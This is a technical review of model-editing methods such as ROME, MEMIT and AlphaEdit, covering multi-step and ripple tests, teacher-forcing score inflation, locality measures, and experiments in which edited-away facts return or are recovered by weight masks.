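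As edits accumulate, accuracy falls first on facts that nobody meant to change. The batch-equivalent rule removes most of the harm from making edits one after another, but accuracy on unrelated facts in Qwen3-8B still fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Methods such as SCAN store edits outside the weights, so the edits don't compete for space there.

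## Does an edit change what the model knows or only what it answers?

Suppose a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, and the edit survives every later update. A person who believed the new fact would conclude that the tower is in France and that visitors to Seattle can no longer go up it. ROME and MEMIT do not require the edited model to draw such conclusions. Both methods search for a vector that makes "Paris" likely after one prompt, and the standard tests mostly use prompts that request the same fact in other words.

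### Why the answer can change without its consequences

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, trace the problem to the data in an edit request. An ideal edit makes the model's distribution P match a target distribution p over the edit text, so that the divergence between them is zero:

KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / P(x))

A question about which country the Space Needle is in never appears in the edit text, so its probability under p is zero and it drops out of the sum. An edited model might answer "France", "the United States" or "Paris" and fit the edit equally well. The answer depends on the original weights, the choice of layer and the details of the search.

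ROME and MEMIT tend towards the third model, because their key contains the subject's name without the relation. When Ye and colleagues asked about a different relation of the edited subject, the newly written answer was more probable than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases after a MEMIT edit, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. When they kept the relation and changed the subject, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% before editing.

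Some of this comes from the high learning rate that later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. It makes the search for the target vector take very large steps. The code then shortens the vector if it has grown too long, but the targets still end up far outside the normal range of hidden states. When Ye and colleagues reduced MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, it did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three sets of constraints to address the same problem.

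The order of the layers causes another difficulty. The question "In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair?" doesn't name the Space Needle, so the model has to work out which tower it means. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. If the model identifies the tower only at layer 12, the edited layers have already run, and any later layer that supplies the city still has its original weights.

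### Questions that take several steps

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine an edited fact with other facts. They found that the editing methods of the time often failed to carry the new fact through to the answers. In an example from *ACE*, an edit changes the athlete Mark Trumbo's sport from basketball to football. The country where his sport originated should then change from the United States to Italy, which the example gives as football's country of origin.

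*ACE* ran newer tests on MQuAKE questions that the unedited models could already answer. The table shows how often the edit itself succeeded and how often the model answered the multi-step question correctly, in percent:

| Method | GPT-J: edit | GPT-J: several steps | Qwen3-8B: edit | Qwen3-8B: several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.4 | 3.5 | 97.1 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 35.0 | 51.8 | 28.8 |
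| MEMIT | 62.8 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 18.7 |
| PMET | 81.6 | 37.0 | 75.6 | 20.8 |
| ACE | 99.8 | 46.5 | 99.4 | 58.2 |

ROME and MEMIT scored low partly because many of their edits failed outright. Other researchers have reported almost perfect success for single edits to GPT-J, so the baselines here were probably weaker than they could have been. Assuming a correct multi-step answer requires a successful edit, about 55% of ROME's successful edits in GPT-J carried over to multi-step questions. For fine-tuning, the figure is below 4%, even though nearly all its edits succeeded.

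Scores were much lower on chains with more than one edited fact. In GPT-J, ROME's score fell from 44.5% with one edited fact to 5.1% with four, and MEMIT's fell from 64.3% to 8.2%.

To find out why, the researchers looked for two kinds of neurons. "Value neurons" directly raise the probability of the final answer. "Query neurons" respond to the intermediate step, such as Trumbo's sport, and activate value neurons in later layers. Removing the top 100 query neurons from layer 16 of GPT-J lowered performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and removing those in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. Far fewer value neurons then became active in the next layers. In layer 19, for example, the number fell from 33 to 7.

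The ACE method therefore edits both query and value layers, using multi-step prompts. Leaving out the three most important query layers lowered its score in GPT-J by 16.5%, and leaving out the two most important value layers lowered it by 26.9%. These results support editing deeper layers as well as early ones, but the exact locations are uncertain because the paper places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, and the model has only 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27.

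### Ripple effects

A second test set from 2023, RippleEdits by Cohen and colleagues, separates two kinds of two-step question. In one, the prompt names the edited subject, and the answer requires a further fact about the edit's new answer, as in "In which country is the Space Needle?" In the other, the prompt identifies the subject through another fact, as in the World's Fair question.

Cao and colleagues used 120 of these edits in their 2026 study. The results are in percent:

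| Method | GPT-2 XL: subject named | GPT-2 XL: subject not named | Llama-2-7B: subject named | Llama-2-7B: subject not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| New fact in the prompt | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ROME | 22 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 24 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

Given the order of the layers, we would expect the near-total failure when the prompt doesn't name the subject. But that order can't fully explain the failure, because fine-tuning and putting the new fact in the prompt failed too.

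Two methods that adjust the model's activations as it runs, SAKE and MEGA, the paper's own method, scored between 24% and 45% on questions that don't name the subject. But fewer of their edits succeeded in the first place, with rates of 45% to 47% for SAKE and 80% to 82% for MEGA, compared with 96% to 99% for ROME.

### What happens when the model can reason in writing

Most of these tests check whether the model produces the final answer as the next few words of a sentence. Ye and colleagues instead asked multi-step questions through the ordinary chat format, without any instruction to reason. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged how well each reply agreed with the edited fact, on a scale they converted to 0 to 100:

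| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

These are average grades, so they don't directly give the share of correct answers. With ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the replies received the highest grade and 24.2% the lowest. Most replies therefore either used the new fact fully or ignored it.

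Writing out the intermediate fact explains much of the improvement. Of that model's correct replies, 81.3% stated this fact before the final answer. The edit only has to work on the simple question it was made for, such as where the Space Needle is. Once the model has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, it can use what it already knew about Paris to answer "France".

This is the best evidence that narrow edits can have wider consequences, although the weights may still contain no direct link from the Space Needle to France. The benefit may disappear when a model answers without writing out the steps. Ye and colleagues also argue that stronger models combine facts better, but their evidence is modest. MEMIT's score rose from 47 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 61 in one with 9 billion.

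### Letting the edited model write its own answer

The usual measure of an edit's success is also easier to satisfy than it seems. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The Mirage of Model Editing* with the question of who wrote "If I Were a Boy". The right answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but their example model would answer "Beyoncé is the writer".

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, where the test code supplies the correct earlier words before each prediction. In one example, the model predicts "Beyoncé" as the first word, but the code replaces it with the correct word, "BC", before the model predicts the next. The five predictions are "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad". "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad" match the correct answer, so a wrong answer scores 60%.

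Yang and colleagues changed four parts of the procedure:

| | Usual test | Their test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | Instructions or other context, then the question |
| Earlier words of the answer | The correct ones | The model's own |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model finishes |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | Another language model judges the whole answer |

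They also built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used the ones that each model got wrong. For ROME they used the version with consistent keys. These are the success rates for single edits to Llama-3-8B, in percent:

| Method | zsRE: usual | zsRE: free answer | CounterFact: usual | CounterFact: free answer | QAEdit: usual | QAEdit: free answer |
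|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100 | 70.6 | 100 | 91.6 | 100 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 82.0 | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 80.3 | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

Teacher forcing and cutting off the answer at the correct length inflated the scores the most. Adding context to the prompt had a smaller effect on ROME and MEMIT, lowering their scores by about six points when the rest of the usual test stayed the same.

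The paper's best-known figure is an average success rate of 38.5% on QAEdit, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. It averages six methods in Llama-2-7B, two of which lower it sharply. GRACE scored 1.2% and WISE 21.6%, mostly because the edited models gave the right answer and then added something false. The other four methods averaged 52%, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%. That is still a large fall, but the six-method average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did.

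The usual test can also give lower scores than the new procedure. On reworded CounterFact prompts in Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 42.2% under the usual test and 49.1% under the new one. After 1,000 successive edits, however, the methods' average success rate was only about 10%.

The scoring method can also affect the result. Evaluations on some newer datasets search the output for the right string, which takes less compute than asking another language model. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked such matches by hand and found that string matching tends to count wrong answers as right.

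### Whether other answers really stay the same

Specificity scores also have problems, partly because a test can't show that an edit preserved knowledge the model never had. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 unrelated questions from zsRE and found that, before any editing, Llama-3-8B's answers agreed with the dataset's for only about a third of them.

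Teacher forcing hides this problem. On the questions the model got wrong, it predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly, close to the 40.6% on the questions it got right. For example, once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess whatever the question was.

CounterFact's specificity test has a different weakness. It checks only whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one. If an edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow makes the model place Agricultural Bank in Izmir, the edit still passes this check as long as "Ankara" is more probable than "Glasgow" for the bank.

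Liu and colleagues compared the model with itself instead. One of their measures checks whether the most probable next token after an unrelated question is the same before and after editing, as some of the newer MEMIT variants' tests already do. They wrote 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in a single batch and obtained these results, in percent:

| Method | CounterFact: usual score | CounterFact: top token unchanged | zsRE: usual score | zsRE: top token unchanged |
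|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| EMMET | 87.3 | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |

On zsRE, the usual score rose after editing, while the model's first token changed for more than half the questions. PMET had the highest usual score of the five methods and changed the first token for the most questions.

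The usual score also barely changes with λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to old knowledge. When Liu and colleagues reduced λ by a factor of 10,000, the CounterFact score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share of unchanged top tokens fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Many earlier claims that one method preserves knowledge slightly better than another may therefore mean little.

The new measure probably exaggerates the loss of knowledge. A model that used to begin with "The answer is Ankara" and now begins with "Ankara" counts as changed. This may explain much of the drop on zsRE. The share of unrelated questions on which the model's predictions exactly matched the dataset's answer rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.1% after MEMIT and 9.9% after PMET. The edits seem to have made the model answer more briefly, in the style of the dataset. A fairer test would compare the meaning of the full answers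 before and after the edit.

### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested edits with multiple-choice questions that list the model's original answer and the new one. In one version the model can also answer that it is uncertain. They call it surface compliance when an edited model gives the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the list. In their example, the model writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe but chooses its original answer, "New Gods", from the list.

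They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and with two methods from another family, RLEdit and UltraEdit, which map edit requests directly to weight changes. They did not test ROME or MEMIT. The figures are the percentage of new answers:

| Test | No edit | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Exact match in a free answer | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
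| Multiple choice | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit, the method closest to MEMIT, largely passes the test. The other two score only slightly above the unedited model in the paper's results table, although the text says they score below it. Surface compliance therefore seems to be a fault of particular methods, not necessarily of every edit to the weights.

AlphaEdit did worse when Gu and colleagues updated the same facts again. After a second round of edits with different answers, the model chose the newest answer 56.6% of the time. When a third round restored the first round's answers, the figure was 56.8%, well below the original 79.4%. This matters for facts that change repeatedly, such as who holds a public office.

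Putting a passage that supported the original answer before the question also reduced AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, while the unedited model's fell only from 33.7% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model more sensitive to such passages because it weakens the old answer without precisely replacing it. But models are supposed to use what they read, and even the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when a passage supported it. Following a passage therefore doesn't by itself show that an edit was superficial.

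### When the old answer comes back

A multiple-choice question has to mention the old answer, and that alone may help bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They used ROME to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3-8B. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but it answered "Joe Biden" when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the same sentence.

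They tried three kinds of introduction: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. These are the percentages of cases in which Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

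Xie and colleagues built this test from cases where they had already seen the effect, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary edits fail. They do show that high efficacy offers little protection against the effect, since AlphaEdit's efficacy was 100% on the same facts.

In the edited model, the new answer still ranked above the old one at the last subject token in the early layers, although the introduction weakened it. The old answer grew stronger at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads in later layers brought it in. (Attention heads are the units in each layer that carry information between tokens.) Switching off the most active of these heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% after ROME edits and from 56.9% to 37.4% after MEMIT edits. The new answer's probability rose by only three to four percentage points.

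Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge, but a simpler possibility is that the heads copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt, since all three introductions concern the old answer and two state it outright. A useful control would be to introduce the sentence with "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" Copying would explain the result if the model then answered "Angela Merkel" about as often as it had answered "Joe Biden". If only the old president came back, the answer would have to come from knowledge still in the model.

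### Recovering the old fact from the weights

*One Mask to Rule Them All* provides better evidence that the old facts survive, because its test prompts don't need to mention the old answer. The researchers trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights in an edited matrix and sets the others to zero. For each model, they trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits and another on a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits. The training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

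They then applied each mask to edits it had never seen, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. The table gives the percentage of weights the mask removed from one edited layer and the percentage of cases in which the old answer again became more probable than the new one. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction matched that of the original model:

| Method and model | Weights removed | Old answer preferred again | Original top prediction |
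|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

A mask shared by all facts is unlikely to contain the answer to a question about an unfamiliar subject. The original answer must mostly have come from the rest of the model or from the weights the mask kept.

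ROME adds a single rank-one matrix to the old weights, so anyone who knows that matrix can subtract it and recover the original model exactly. With the mask, someone can often undo an edit without knowing what it was. For MEMIT, masking only one of the edited layers was enough.

The mask worked mostly by removing later layers' excess attention to the edited information, which was strongest in layers 19 to 21 of LLaMA-3.2. The feed-forward layers after the edit had still processed the old fact much as before, apart from a late spike that disappeared when the mask removed the excess attention. When the researchers left the mask in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate of those edits fell from 98% to 38%.

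These findings fit those of Cao and colleagues, who found that attention in the middle and later layers does most to promote the new answer after an edit. They are also compatible with the study by Xie and colleagues, in which later attention brought back the old answer, because attention can carry whatever the earlier tokens contain. With an ordinary prompt, it carries the edited information about the subject. When the prompt also contains "Joe Biden", it can carry that name as well, and the two compete.

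Cao and colleagues also tested prompts that cast doubt on the edited fact. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL kept the new answer in 36% of cases on one measure and 7% on the other. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 25% and 3%. MEGA, a steering method that doesn't change any weights, scored 100% on both. This suggests that an edit can be much more robust even while the old fact remains in the model.

### The case for narrow edits

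A defender of these methods can reply that a complete change of belief is too high a standard. If a company's chatbot names the wrong chief executive, it is useful to correct its answer to that question and to rewordings of it, even if the model can't work out who the new executive's former colleagues were. In a chat, the model may be able to work this out by writing down the new name first.

The defence is also right that other ways of updating a model fail many of the same tests. Fine-tuning did worse than ROME and MEMIT on the MQuAKE questions, on nearly all the ripple tests and in the chat experiment. In free-form answers, it did better on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B but worse on zsRE and QAEdit. Old answers were somewhat less likely to return after fine-tuning.

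A more recent comparison shows how much fine-tuning can disturb other answers. LocFT-BF, the carefully tuned version discussed earlier, came with no test of neighbouring facts. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, ran it on 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B and measured how many of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts survived. Their own method, KLOD, is also a form of fine-tuning. It stops raising the new answer's probability at 0.85 and tries to keep the relative probabilities of all other words as they were. The results are in percent and come from teacher forcing:

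| Method | Edits succeed | Rewordings | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |

LocFT-BF learned nearly every new answer but also changed nearly every unrelated prediction. Its average score on general tests fell from 62.1 to 41.9 in this experiment, although its developers had reported almost no decline. It did much better on zsRE, where 51.2% of unrelated predictions stayed the same and general scores did not fall. KLOD's improvement shows that the choice of loss function matters a lot, but even KLOD changed more than half of the unrelated predictions on CounterFact.

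Even though other methods have weaknesses too, a changed answer doesn't show that the model's knowledge has changed. A narrow edit is still a reasonable choice when the alternatives are no better and someone can test the questions that matter. But it is a poor way to delete private or dangerous information, because the masking experiments show that someone with access to the weights may be able to undo it.
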